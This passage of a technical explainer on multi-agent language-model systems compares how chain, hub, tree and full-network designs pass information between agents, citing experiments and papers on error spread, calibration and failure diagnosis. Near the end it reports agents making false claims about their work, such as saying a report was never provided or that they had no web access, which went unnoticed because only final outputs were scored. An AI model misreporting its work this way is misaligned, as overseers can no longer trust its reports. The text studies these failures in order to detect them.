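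The hub has to read all 20 reports of 2,000 tokens each, or 40,000 tokens. If that is the most it can read, adding workers means shortening every report, and with 40 workers each gets only 1,000 tokens. In a full network, each agent reads the other 19 reports, or 38,000 tokens, so the group reads 760,000 in total, compared with 38,000 for all the agents in a chain.

A hub sees every report, but its workers learn of one another's findings only if the hub passes them on. If agent A reports the 14:02 errors from the earlier example and agent B reports the 14:02 database backup, the hub can notice that the times match. Agent A could search its log for traces of the backup, but it won't know to look unless the hub mentions it. If the hub forwarded every report to every worker, the workers would have to read as much as in a full network, on top of what the hub reads. Sending each worker a 2,000-token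 summary instead would add only 40,000 tokens in total, but the hub would then decide what to leave out.

| | Relay chain | Hub | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most hops between two agents | n − 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reading load | One message per agent | All reports for the hub, little for the workers | All other reports for every agent |
| Who learns what | Later agents learn what earlier ones passed on; earlier agents learn nothing from later ones | The hub learns every report; workers learn what it sends back | Every agent learns whatever any agent wrote |
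| Where an error can spread | To every later agent | From a worker to the hub, and to the other workers if the hub repeats it | Directly to every agent |

An error by the hub can reach every worker. In a full network, each agent can at least check a doubtful claim against the original reports.

### Experiments on groups of people

Psychologists began comparing these arrangements around 1950. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Alex Bavelas developed experiments in which people could pass notes only along the channels the experimenter left open. His student Harold Leavitt ran the best-known one, reported in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns on Group Performance* (1951). Five people sat around a table with partitions between them. Each had a card showing five of six symbols, and each card lacked a different one, so only one symbol appeared on all five. The group had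 to find that symbol, and did the task 15 times with new cards each time.

Leavitt compared a wheel (a hub with four outer members), a line, a Y shape and a circle. In the wheel, the outer members sent their symbols to the person in the middle, who worked out the answer and sent it back. Almost everyone in these groups named that person as the leader. The circle groups sent the most notes and made the most errors, but their members enjoyed the task more than the outer members of a wheel did.

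This task suits a hub because the person in the middle has only a few symbols to compare. Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon added a full network in 1955. Full-network groups found it harder to organise themselves than hub groups did, but the ones that succeeded worked about as fast. Marvin Shaw's 1964 review of later experiments found that centralised groups were usually faster on simple problems and slower on complex ones. Shaw attributed this partly to "saturation", in which the person in the middle has too much to handle. A hub agent can have the same problem because its context has a fixed size.

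In Leavitt's line, notes could travel both ways and the person in the middle usually worked out the answer, so it was not a relay chain. Current papers also use "chain" to mean different things. In *COOP²*, agents in a "chain" see all the earlier messages, so a fact doesn't disappear just because the latest agent didn't repeat it. Anyone applying a result about chains should first check what each agent could read.

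### When a tree beats a hub

If a hub can't read all the reports, a designer can add intermediate agents that each read a few reports and send a summary upward. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when such a *tree* is worth building.

In the main version of the model, agents vote on a yes-or-no question. An agent's *edge* over a coin toss is μ = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that its vote is right. Each message preserves a share γ of this edge. If γ is 0.9, the receiver takes the vote the wrong way round 5% of the time. After L hops along a chain, the edge is

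μ_L = γᴸ × μ₀.

An agent that is right 80% of the time has an edge of 0.6. After five hops with γ at 0.9, the edge is 0.35 and the vote is right only 68% of the time. It can't recover, because none of the agents along the way examines anything new. A chain can still improve on its first agent's answer if later agents run a check or find another source. (Real chains don't lose information at a constant rate, as the previous section showed.)

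Liu and colleagues also prove that a hub with unlimited reading capacity could do at least as well as any other arrangement working from the same reports. The result follows from the data-processing inequality, so it too assumes an ideal reader.

In the model, the reading limit is the reason to prefer a tree to a hub. If the hub can read W tokens and each message has m, it can handle at most W/m workers. In a tree, the same limit applies separately to each agent in the middle. With the numbers above, twenty middle agents could each read twenty reports and together cover 400 workers.

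The extra workers help only if their votes survive the journey. Three agents that are each right 55% of the time, with independent errors, produce a majority that is right about 57.5% of the time, so their edge grows from 0.10 to 0.15. Lossy messages and shared errors reduce this growth. For a small edge, each layer multiplies it by

α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × g),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors and g is the growth factor when errors are independent, which is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. If γ is 0.9 and ρ is 0.4, groups of three give an α of 1.17, and each layer strengthens the signal. If ρ is 0.8, α falls to 0.99, each layer weakens the signal slightly, and a tall enough tree does no better than a coin toss. Groups of five would bring α back up to 1.06. Even when α is above 1, the edge stops growing at a ceiling short of certainty, because every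 message loses something.

The designer could also keep the hub and spend the extra tokens on its existing workers, by letting each of them think for longer. Suppose a worker's edge grows in proportion to xᵝ, where x is its computation. Before either arrangement reaches its ceiling, a tree overtakes a full hub as the budget grows only if

log α / log b > β,

where b is the size of each group. With α at 1.17 and groups of three, the left side is about 0.14. The tree therefore wins only if doubling a worker's computation would raise its edge by less than about 10%. With majority votes, the left side can never exceed 0.5, so if doubling the computation raises the edge by more than about 41%, no such tree can catch up.

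Liu and colleagues checked the threshold for α with simulated votes, not with language models. The simulation makes the same assumptions as the model, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how well the model describes real agents. The model also leaves out evidence that has to be combined. If agents A and B report to different middle agents, each middle agent may drop "14:02" as a detail, and the agent at the top won't see that the times match. Workers whose findings may bear on each other should therefore report to the same agent.

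### How far errors and insights travel

Links between agents can spread mistakes as well as useful findings. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with six agents answering multiple-choice exam questions. They started with a full network and removed links at random until only a chain remained.

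In the error test, one agent was made to give a wrong answer to each of 500 questions that the group had originally answered correctly. A score based on whether the group's answer then changed was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the full network. In the opposite test, one agent was given the right answer to each of 500 questions that the group had got wrong. Here the full network did better, scoring 10.5% higher than the chain. The score gives less weight to agents with many links, so the raw differences in changed answers were probably larger.

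The group answered the most questions correctly when it had some, but not all, of the possible links between agents. Shen and colleagues conclude that accurate agents should have many links and error-prone agents should have few. This is hard to arrange in advance because a designer rarely knows which agent will be wrong about a given question. Two existing methods that learn which links or agents to remove did no better than random networks with a moderate number of links.

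All six agents ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, which may have been more easily swayed by a confident mistake than current models. The networks also had no loops, so within a round, even in the "full" network, an agent could read only the output of agents that had run before it. This arrangement is close to what *COOP²* calls a chain.

### What a majority means

Many teams of agents settle a question by vote and treat the share of votes as their confidence in the answer. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same share can mean different things depending on how the agents are arranged. The experiments covered independent agents, a debate, a chain, a hub and a tree on five sets of questions, with groups that mixed language models.

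When independent agents answered school mathematics problems, the most common answer was right more often than its share of the votes suggested. Suppose four of ten agents answer 18 and the other six give six different numbers. The answer 18 has only 40% of the votes but is probably right, because agents that make unrelated mistakes rarely reach the same wrong number.

A chain answering questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, had the opposite problem. Its agents often agreed on a wrong answer, so the vote share was too high. A later agent may repeat an earlier answer it has read, in which case its vote adds little evidence. The section "Choosing what to send: a verdict, a probability or the evidence" explains this double counting. But the two examples differ in their questions as well as their arrangement. Models can learn the same misconception in training,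 so some of the agreement might have occurred without any messages.

Across all the arrangements and question sets, the vote share differed from the actual accuracy by about 18 percentage points on average. Standard methods that correct the vote share using past results cut this to about 7 points, but they can't distinguish an independent majority from one that formed because agents copied each other. Huang and colleagues trained a model that also compares the group's answers with those the same agents give without communicating. Its average error was 5.6 points, and 6.6 points on arrangements left out of its training. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.73 for the vote share.

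They then used these confidence estimates to choose between the five arrangements for each question. This gave the right answer 67.2% of the time, while the best fixed arrangement for each question set averaged 65.2%. The gain is small for the compute needed to run all five arrangements on every question. Designers can apply the same idea with less compute by having every agent record an answer before it reads anyone else's. They can then see how much of the final agreement existed before the agents read each other's answers.

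### Results on longer tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks that, unlike exam questions, require many steps and tools. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from late 2025, and gave every arrangement the same tools and comparable total computation. The table shows average success rates for five of the six sets.

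| Task | Single agent | Hub | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The hub and the full network were never more than about five points apart. Using a team at all made a much bigger difference, up to 29 points in either direction.

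The records of the runs help explain this. In financial analysis, one worker could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the hub combined what they found. A single agent had to search the sources one after another and didn't get far into any of them. In Minecraft, a game in which players build items from materials, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The hub had one worker check the recipe and another check the inventory, though each check took only a moment. The messages about these subtasks used computation the agents needed for the work.

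Teams also took more turns. A single agent averaged 7.2, a full network 26.1 and a hub 27.7. A hub whose workers could also write to each other took 44.3 turns and succeeded slightly less often than the plain hub.

On the web research tasks, Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models. In all three model families, a weak hub with strong workers did better than a strong hub with weak workers. If a designer can afford the strong model for only some agents, it may help more in the workers, which gather the evidence.

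### The figures 17.2 and 4.4

In a widely quoted result, Kim and colleagues found that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a hub limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as many tasks as a single agent, because the single agent already failed 53% of its tasks.

The current version of the paper separates two measures. The *task-level* measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and the paper puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and the single agent 46.6%, which implies a ratio of about 1.18. For the hub and the full network, the average success rates imply a ratio of about 1.0, meaning they failed about as often as the single agent.

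The *trace-level* measure uses the tokens in the run records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures between agents cause. The 17.2 and 4.4 are values of this measure, and the full network's value is 7.8. Once the analysis accounted for other differences between the teams, such as their efficiency, the measure didn't reliably predict success. The highest value, 17.2, is also hard to interpret because it belongs to the independent agents, which never communicated and had no coordination failures in a separate count of error types.

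That count of error types is more useful for judging handoffs because it includes failures to use a fact or relationship that the agents had already established. The rate of these failures was 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for the full network and 8.3% for the hub, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. This suggests that a hub can recover information an agent working alone would lose track of.

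Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of models and tasks in software repair and command-line work. But the full network beat the single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The strictest statistical check also gives the rule less support than the paper claims. The finding that teams do better on tasks that single agents find easier passes this check, but the finding that extra agents help less on those tasks does not, partly because there are only six sets of tasks. The threshold is a reasonable basis for testing a single agent first, but not a reliable cutoff.

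### One agent with the same budget

A team often beats a single agent only because it uses more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* removes that advantage by giving both the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. It tested four models, without tools, on two sets of questions, some of which required combining four or more facts. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent and three of the five team designs.

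| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain | Debate | Independent agents and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

In the chain, a planner split the question into steps, each worker took one step and passed its result on, and a final agent wrote the answer. The chain trailed the single agent by about four points at both larger budgets. The other teams nearly caught up with the single agent at 10,000 tokens, but they added complexity without improving accuracy.

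The chain can lose information it has already found. In an analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers with 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent was right and the chain wrong on 124 questions. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. The chain also considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent. This sometimes led it away from the question, but it also helped it correctly answer 72 questions that the single agent got wrong.

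The single agent lost its lead to the chain and the debate when it had only 100 thinking tokens, which was too few for it to reason usefully. About half of the chain's lead at that budget came from Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions, and the Gemini models didn't reliably keep to their budgets.

The other condition was a badly damaged context. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens given to Qwen3-30B with blanks or random words, the chain did better than the single agent. The single agent did better when they replaced only 30%, when they added irrelevant sentences and, by a small margin, when they deleted 70% of the tokens. A chain may help when one agent can't separate useful material from misleading material, but a long context alone isn't enough reason to use a chain.

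These results apply when one agent can have all the evidence. They don't cover cases where the evidence exceeds one agent's context, where only some agents may see certain records, or where agents gather new evidence. In the financial tasks, the workers searched separate sources, which is probably why the hub beat a single agent by 28 points with comparable computation. Comparing agents at an equal token budget also leaves out time, which matters if twenty workers can search at once.

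### Shared files

Shared files can get around the hub's reading limit. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic recommends letting subagents save some results in shared storage and send the lead agent only a short reference. The lead agent then doesn't have to copy a long report through its own context, and whoever needs the report can read the subagent's original. Anthropic suggests this particularly for code, reports and data visualisations, but gives no measurements of how much it helps.

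If each of the twenty workers sends the hub a 100-token description with a reference to its full report, the hub reads 2,000 tokens instead of 40,000. It can then open the five most relevant reports in full, which adds 10,000 tokens. Workers with access to the same files can read each other's findings without waiting for the hub to forward them, and they don't have to read everything, as they would in a full network.

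Other agents now rely on the description to decide whether to open the file. If agent B describes its report as "database normal", they may not open it and find the 14:02 backup. The file also contains only what the agent chose to save. Saving the original tool results next to the report would help, as access to the full record did in the games with hidden rules.

Shared files can also spread errors. Agents can keep reading an outdated diagnosis until someone corrects it, and two agents that edit the same file may overwrite each other's changes. Agents should therefore record each entry's author, source and time, and add corrections instead of silently replacing earlier entries.

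### Matching the arrangement to the work

A single agent is a sensible starting point because it needs no messages and its results give the designer a baseline for judging a team. The table lists reasons to move to another arrangement and a precaution for each.

| Situation | Arrangement | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| One agent can read all the evidence, or each step depends closely on the last | Single agent | Check that it can still find and use the relevant facts as its context grows |
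| The work has fixed stages, and each stage adds a check or new evidence | Relay chain | Let later agents open the original record |
| The work divides into separate parts, and one agent can read all the reports | Hub | Have the hub send workers the findings that affect their part |
| The reports exceed what the hub can read | Hub with shared files, or a tree if every report needs reading | Write informative file descriptions; put related workers under the same middle agent |
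| A few agents hold facts that affect each other's work | Full network | Give the source of each claim, so that agents can trace errors and don't count evidence twice |
| The decision depends on separate opinions | Independent agents, followed by a vote or a judge | Record each answer before any discussion, and use different models if possible |

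## Testing where the loss occurs

Suppose agent A has traced the server fault to the product-page cache, but agent B clears the checkout cache. Agent A may not have said which cache it meant. It may have said so in the middle of a long message, where agent B overlooked it. Or agent B may have written "product-page cache" in its own notes and still cleared the other one. The wrong repair looks the same in all three cases, but more detail from agent A would help only in the first.

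A good final score doesn't show that the messages worked either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. In one legal task, the lead agent wrote that it hadn't reviewed an expert report because nobody had provided it, but it had never contacted the agent that held the report. False claims of this kind didn't affect the scores, because only the final document was scored.

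### From the sender's context to the receiver's action

*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* divides the loss into three stages. *Externalization* fails when useful content never reaches the message. *Absorption* fails when the receiver doesn't take in content that the message contains. *Action closure* fails when the receiver has the right content but doesn't turn it into the right action. The first failure is omission, and the other two are forms of uptake failure, which this section calls a missed fact and a wrong action.

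The decomposition extends the data-processing inequality from "What an agent believes and what its message carries" by one step. Let Y be the right next step, X the sender's state, M the message, R what the receiver recovers from it, and A the action the receiver takes. Then

I(Y;X) − I(Y;A) = [I(Y;X) − I(Y;M)] + [I(Y;M) − I(Y;R)] + [I(Y;R) − I(Y;A)].

The brackets measure omission, missed facts and wrong actions, in that order. As before, none of them can be negative. The full version also conditions every term on what the receiver already knows, so repeating that knowledge in a message doesn't count as conveying information.

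The formula assumes that the message affects the action only through R. A language model has no obvious point at which reading ends and deciding begins, so nobody can observe R directly. The researchers instead scored the target the receiver named, such as a file, and the action it chose. One case comes from ContextBench, a test of finding the relevant code in large software projects. Deleting a record in Django, a web framework, causes an error, and the right next step is to edit the file deletion.py. A receiver that proposes to edit base.py has the wrong target, while one that proposes only to read deletion.py has the right target but the wrong action. *Joint accuracy* is the share of outputs in which both the target and the action are right.

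A wrong target doesn't reveal whether the sender omitted the file or the receiver missed it. The researchers needed further comparisons to separate these.

### When a message helps

The first test ran one receiver, Qwen3.5-9B, under three conditions: no message, a message of at most 128 tokens, and the sender's full context. The sender was a larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B. The table gives joint accuracy on ContextBench and on ToolSandbox, which tests how well models use software tools during a conversation.

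| Test | No message | Message | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench | 0.633 | 0.775 | 0.294 |
| ToolSandbox | 0.889 | 0.653 | 0.903 |

On ContextBench, the receiver needed more information about the code, and the message supplied it. Giving the receiver the full context more than halved its accuracy, probably because it couldn't find the relevant part. On ToolSandbox, the receiver usually knew what to do already, and the message lowered its accuracy. That drop amounts to 17 steps out of only 72.

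ToolSandbox itself doesn't make messages harmful. When GPT-5.4 wrote the messages and GPT-4o-mini received them, accuracy rose from 0.803 to 1.000.

A stronger sender didn't always help. When a second copy of Qwen3.5-9B replaced the larger sender, accuracy fell from 0.775 to 0.565 on ContextBench but rose from 0.653 to 0.917 on ToolSandbox. Across 41 comparisons, the stronger sender tended to help when the receiver alone was right less than about 63% of the time, and to do harm when it was right more often. Of the 38 that showed any difference, 34 fitted this pattern. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* explains it as a trade-off. A stronger sender may supply more information, but its messages can also be longer or harder for the receiver to use, and a receiver that needs little help gains too little to make up for that. One exception was τ-bench, a customer-service test, where the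 receiver alone was right only 13.9% of the time, yet the stronger sender lowered accuracy by two steps out of 72.

A designer can save tokens by letting software decide when a message is worth sending. On 300 ContextBench cases, a selector built by the same researchers reached 73.7% accuracy with about 1,700 tokens per step. Always sending a message reached 78.7% with about 3,200, and never sending one reached 65.0% with 1,300. On 36 ToolSandbox steps, skipping the message used fewer tokens and was more accurate.

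### The same message for every receiver

In *fixed-message replay*, the tester saves a message and gives the same text to several receivers, so any difference in their results must arise after the message was written. The researchers did this with messages that DeepSeek-V3.1 had written for ContextBench. The table shows five of the eight receivers. Its columns don't multiply exactly because the scores cover slightly different sets of cases.

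| Receiver | Right target | Right action when the target was right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 98.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8% | 98.9% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.7% | 92.6% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5 | 74.1% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 61.3% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

GLM-5 named the right target more often than any other receiver, but its joint accuracy was 38.2%, about half that of DeepSeek-R1. A designer who saw only the joint accuracy might have asked the sender for more detail, which would have done little to help because GLM-5 was already better than the other receivers at identifying the target.

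The researchers also checked that these weren't just badly formatted outputs. In another replay, with messages from GPT-5.4, GLM-5 chose the wrong action in 44.5% of the valid outputs that named the right target, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so in 94.0%. In these cases, the models chose to read a file when only an edit was scored as correct. Reading a file before editing it is often sensible, so some of these "wrong actions" may be cautious first steps. Reading a few such outputs would help a designer judge whether the receiver needs fixing.

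Seven of the eight receivers named the right target in 70–74% of cases. If they failed on the same cases, the messages in those cases probably didn't include the target. Replaying the messages isn't enough to confirm this, because all the receivers could have missed the same badly worded fact.

### Sufficient messages that a model can't use

A sufficient message contains everything an ideal reader needs, but a particular model may still fail with it. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* proves this with a very simple receiver.

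Suppose agent B should leave the cache alone when an error code is 0 to 3 and rebuild it when the code is 4 to 7. Agent B can only compare a number with a fixed cutoff. With the original codes, a cutoff between 3 and 4 always gives the right choice.

Now agent A renumbers the codes, turning 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 2, 4 and 6, and 4, 5, 6 and 7 into 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each new number still stands for exactly one old code, so the message has lost no information. But the right answer now alternates between "leave" and "rebuild" as the numbers rise, and even the best cutoff gets three of the eight codes wrong. As the list of codes grows, the best cutoff's error rate approaches 50%, the same as guessing. Agent A can also drop any amount of irrelevant material while renumbering, so the unusable message can be far shorter than the original context.

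Language models are much more flexible than a cutoff, but they have a milder form of the same problem. A receiver may act correctly on a field labelled "action_type: edit" but fail on "f1: A2", even if the two mean the same thing. When the researchers recoded messages without changing the right answer, accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on τ-bench, 6.0 on ContextBench and 3.5 on ToolSandbox. It didn't change on BFCL, a test of calling software functions.

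### A test procedure

A designer can test for all three kinds of loss using past cases with known answers, if the software saved the sender's context and messages. The designer should first exclude formatting errors, because they can look like lost information. *MASLab (2025)* reports that when AgentVerse, a framework for teams of agents, ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, 57% of its errors on a set of mathematics problems came from outputs in the wrong format.

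The remaining cases go through four steps, with the receiver's model, instructions and tools kept the same throughout.

1. *Run the receiver with no message, with the message and with all the evidence.* A case that it gets right with all the evidence but wrong with the message points to a loss in the handoff. If it gets the case right with no message, a right answer with the message shows little about the message. Each run needs a few repeats, since a model's answers vary by chance.
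2. *Audit which facts arrived.* Before opening the messages, list the facts that decide each case, then look for them in the text. For the facts that are there, ask a copy of the receiver what it learned from the message. If the copy can't report the fact, the receiver probably missed it. If the copy can, but the receiver still acted wrongly, the problem is in the action.
3. *Compare probabilities.* Ask the sender how likely its claim is before it writes the message, and ask a copy of the receiver after it reads the message. If agent A gives 60% and agent B's copy gives 80%, the message has added 20 points of confidence.
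4. *Repair the message and run the receiver again.* Add only the missing fact, or move an overlooked fact to a line of its own. If the receiver now succeeds, the change probably fixed the cause.

The receiver doesn't always perform best when it has all the evidence. On ContextBench, Qwen3.5-9B scored 29.4% with the full context, so a tester who relied on that run would have concluded that the receiver couldn't solve many cases that it could. Adding a fourth run, in which a person has cut the evidence down to the relevant records, is safer.

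The audit questions should go to a copy of the receiver, because asking the receiver itself about a fact may draw its attention to that fact just before it acts.

The test needs both the average change in probability and the average size of the change. Suppose one message turns 60% into 80%, and another turns 90% into 70%. The average change is zero, so the messages don't inflate confidence overall, but the average size is 20 points because each message is off by that much. Comparing the sender's probabilities with the outcomes shows whether the sender was well calibrated. Even when the probabilities are accurate, there can be a reporting loss, as in the connector order.

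The repair needs a control, because any change to a message can change a model's answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to a second copy of the message shows how often that happens. Sun and colleagues' repair of weakened conditions was a test of this kind. They restored one field at a time, which also showed which field mattered most.

### An invented audit of 100 cases

Suppose agent B handles 100 past server faults. It gets 65 right with agent A's messages and 82 right with all the evidence. These totals suggest that the handoff caused 17 more errors, but comparing the two results for each fault gives more information.

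| | Right with all the evidence | Wrong with all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the message | 62 | 3 |
| Wrong with the message | 20 | 15 |

Agent B got 20 cases wrong because of the handoff, but its total number of correct answers fell by 17 because it got three other cases right only with the shorter message. Better messages may not help with the 15 cases it got wrong both times.

Fourteen of the 20 messages lack the decisive fact, so the designer should start with what agent A writes. If nine of the 14 missing facts are that agent A didn't run a check, the obvious first change is to require a "Check not run" field. Replacing agent B with a stronger model would be a poor first step, because the new model still wouldn't receive the missing facts.

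The designer then adds the missing fact to each of the 14 messages and reruns agent B. Suppose it now gets 11 right. In the other three, it may have overlooked the added fact, or the fact may not have been enough. Supplying all 14 facts could therefore raise accuracy from 65% to 76%, if the longer messages don't cause new errors in other cases. The "Check not run" field covers only nine of the 14 facts, so on its own it could raise accuracy to at most 74%, even if agent A fills it in every time.

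The designer asks a copy of agent B what each of the six messages containing the fact said. Suppose the copy fails to report the fact for four of them. Those four messages need plainer wording, or need to state the fact first. The copy reports the fact correctly for the other two, so the designer should change agent B's instructions or have software check the action before it runs. Replaying all six messages with another model would show whether the problem is specific to agent B.

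The 14 omissions make up 70% of the 20 failures, but with so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The severity of the failures matters as well as their number. If one of the six uptake failures deleted unfinished customer orders, and the 14 omissions only delayed repairs by a few minutes, the designer should deal with the deletion first.

Past cases also can't show everything that will happen with new ones. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually moving to settings where a failure could do more harm.

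### Finding failures in real runs

Designers often can't rerun a real job or don't know the right answer, but they can read the saved record of the run, called a *trace*, and label what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides labels for 14 kinds of failure, based on an analysis of 150 traces and grouped into three categories. *Specification issues* include ignoring the task's instructions. *Inter-agent misalignment* includes withholding information and ignoring what another agent wrote. *Task verification* covers stopping too early and checking the result badly.

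Human annotators agreed closely on these labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also built a language-model judge to apply the labels at scale, and released more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven frameworks.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally (2026)* breaks down failures by label, and inter-agent misalignment accounts for 32.3% of them. The table shows some of the individual labels.

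| Label | Rate |
|---|---|
| Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| Approving a wrong result | 9.1% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.8% |

The figure for withheld information probably understates how often agents omit facts. A reader can easily see in a trace that an agent ignored a message, but can notice a missing fact only if it appears elsewhere in the trace, such as in a tool result. An omission may also be mislabeled as disobedience, because if agent A never passes on a requirement, agent B may seem to have ignored it.

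A label also doesn't show that the mistake caused the failure. In the same study, the "wrong result approved" label applied to 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

Automatic labelling adds its own errors. In *MAESTRO (2026)*, three additional language models judged the same final answers against the correct ones and sometimes disagreed about the detailed cause of a failure. The paper also found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal, so a designer who reads only the traces of crashed runs will miss many failures.

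### Using the arrangement as a clue

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 851 of Cemri and colleagues' traces to test whether a judge diagnoses failures better when it knows how the agents were arranged. Failure types differed between arrangements far more than chance would explain. Layered pipelines, which resemble relay chains, had more withheld and ignored information than expected. Hubs had more verification failures, while agents with a shared transcript more often drifted from the task or acted against their own reasoning.

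In one trace with a shared transcript, agents were building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer asked them to support interrupted transfers and check for incomplete files. The tester could read this request but wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. Each message fits the one before it, so a judge has to compare the tests with the reviewer's request to see the uptake failure.

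These results don't show that the arrangement caused the differences. In the main set, all the pipelines came from ChatDev, all the hubs from Magentic and all the shared transcripts from MetaGPT, so the frameworks' prompts and tasks could explain the pattern just as well. Liu and colleagues also ran all the arrangements in one framework and reported broadly similar patterns, but they had planted faults in most of those runs.

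For the diagnosis, they gave the judge the name of the arrangement, its usual failure rates and a short description of its typical problems. They scored the labels with macro-F1, which balances false alarms against missed failures and gives each of the 14 kinds of failure equal weight. A perfect judge scores 1. The extra context raised a small GPT model's score from 0.173 to 0.350 and GPT-5.4's from 0.372 to 0.399. On a separate set of runs with planted faults, the gains were only 0.017 and 0.036. Much of the small model's gain on the first set may therefore have come from knowing which labels were common there.

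Even the best of these scores is too low for a designer to trust individual labels, but the labels can still help the designer choose which traces a person should read first.

### Checking traces against logs

Messages alone can't show whether an agent's claims were true, so Shekkizhar and colleagues scored each run on what the software environment recorded, whether the final result was right, and how each agent behaved towards the others. They could check a claim such as "I have no access" against the environment's record. In one case, an agent claimed to have no web access because its usual browser tool was off, although it could retrieve web pages through a command line.

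The records also show that agents sometimes had the right fact but failed to act on it. A shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait for stock contradicted a warehouse list showing the item was available, but it abandoned the purchase anyway. In some security tasks, an agent correctly identified the attacker's computer in its written explanation but entered a decoy in the field that counted. A search of the messages would have found the right fact but missed the error, so an audit also has to check the form or command in which an agent acts on the fact.

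Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent reopened a source to test another agent's factual claim. In many of their scenarios, only one agent could open the source, so the others may have had no way to check. Analysis agents did much of the labelling, and the researchers draw conclusions about which failures occur, but not how often. Still, a designer shouldn't count on the receiver to catch a false claim. The software that delivers messages can run the check, for example by comparing a reported result with the saved tool output before delivery.
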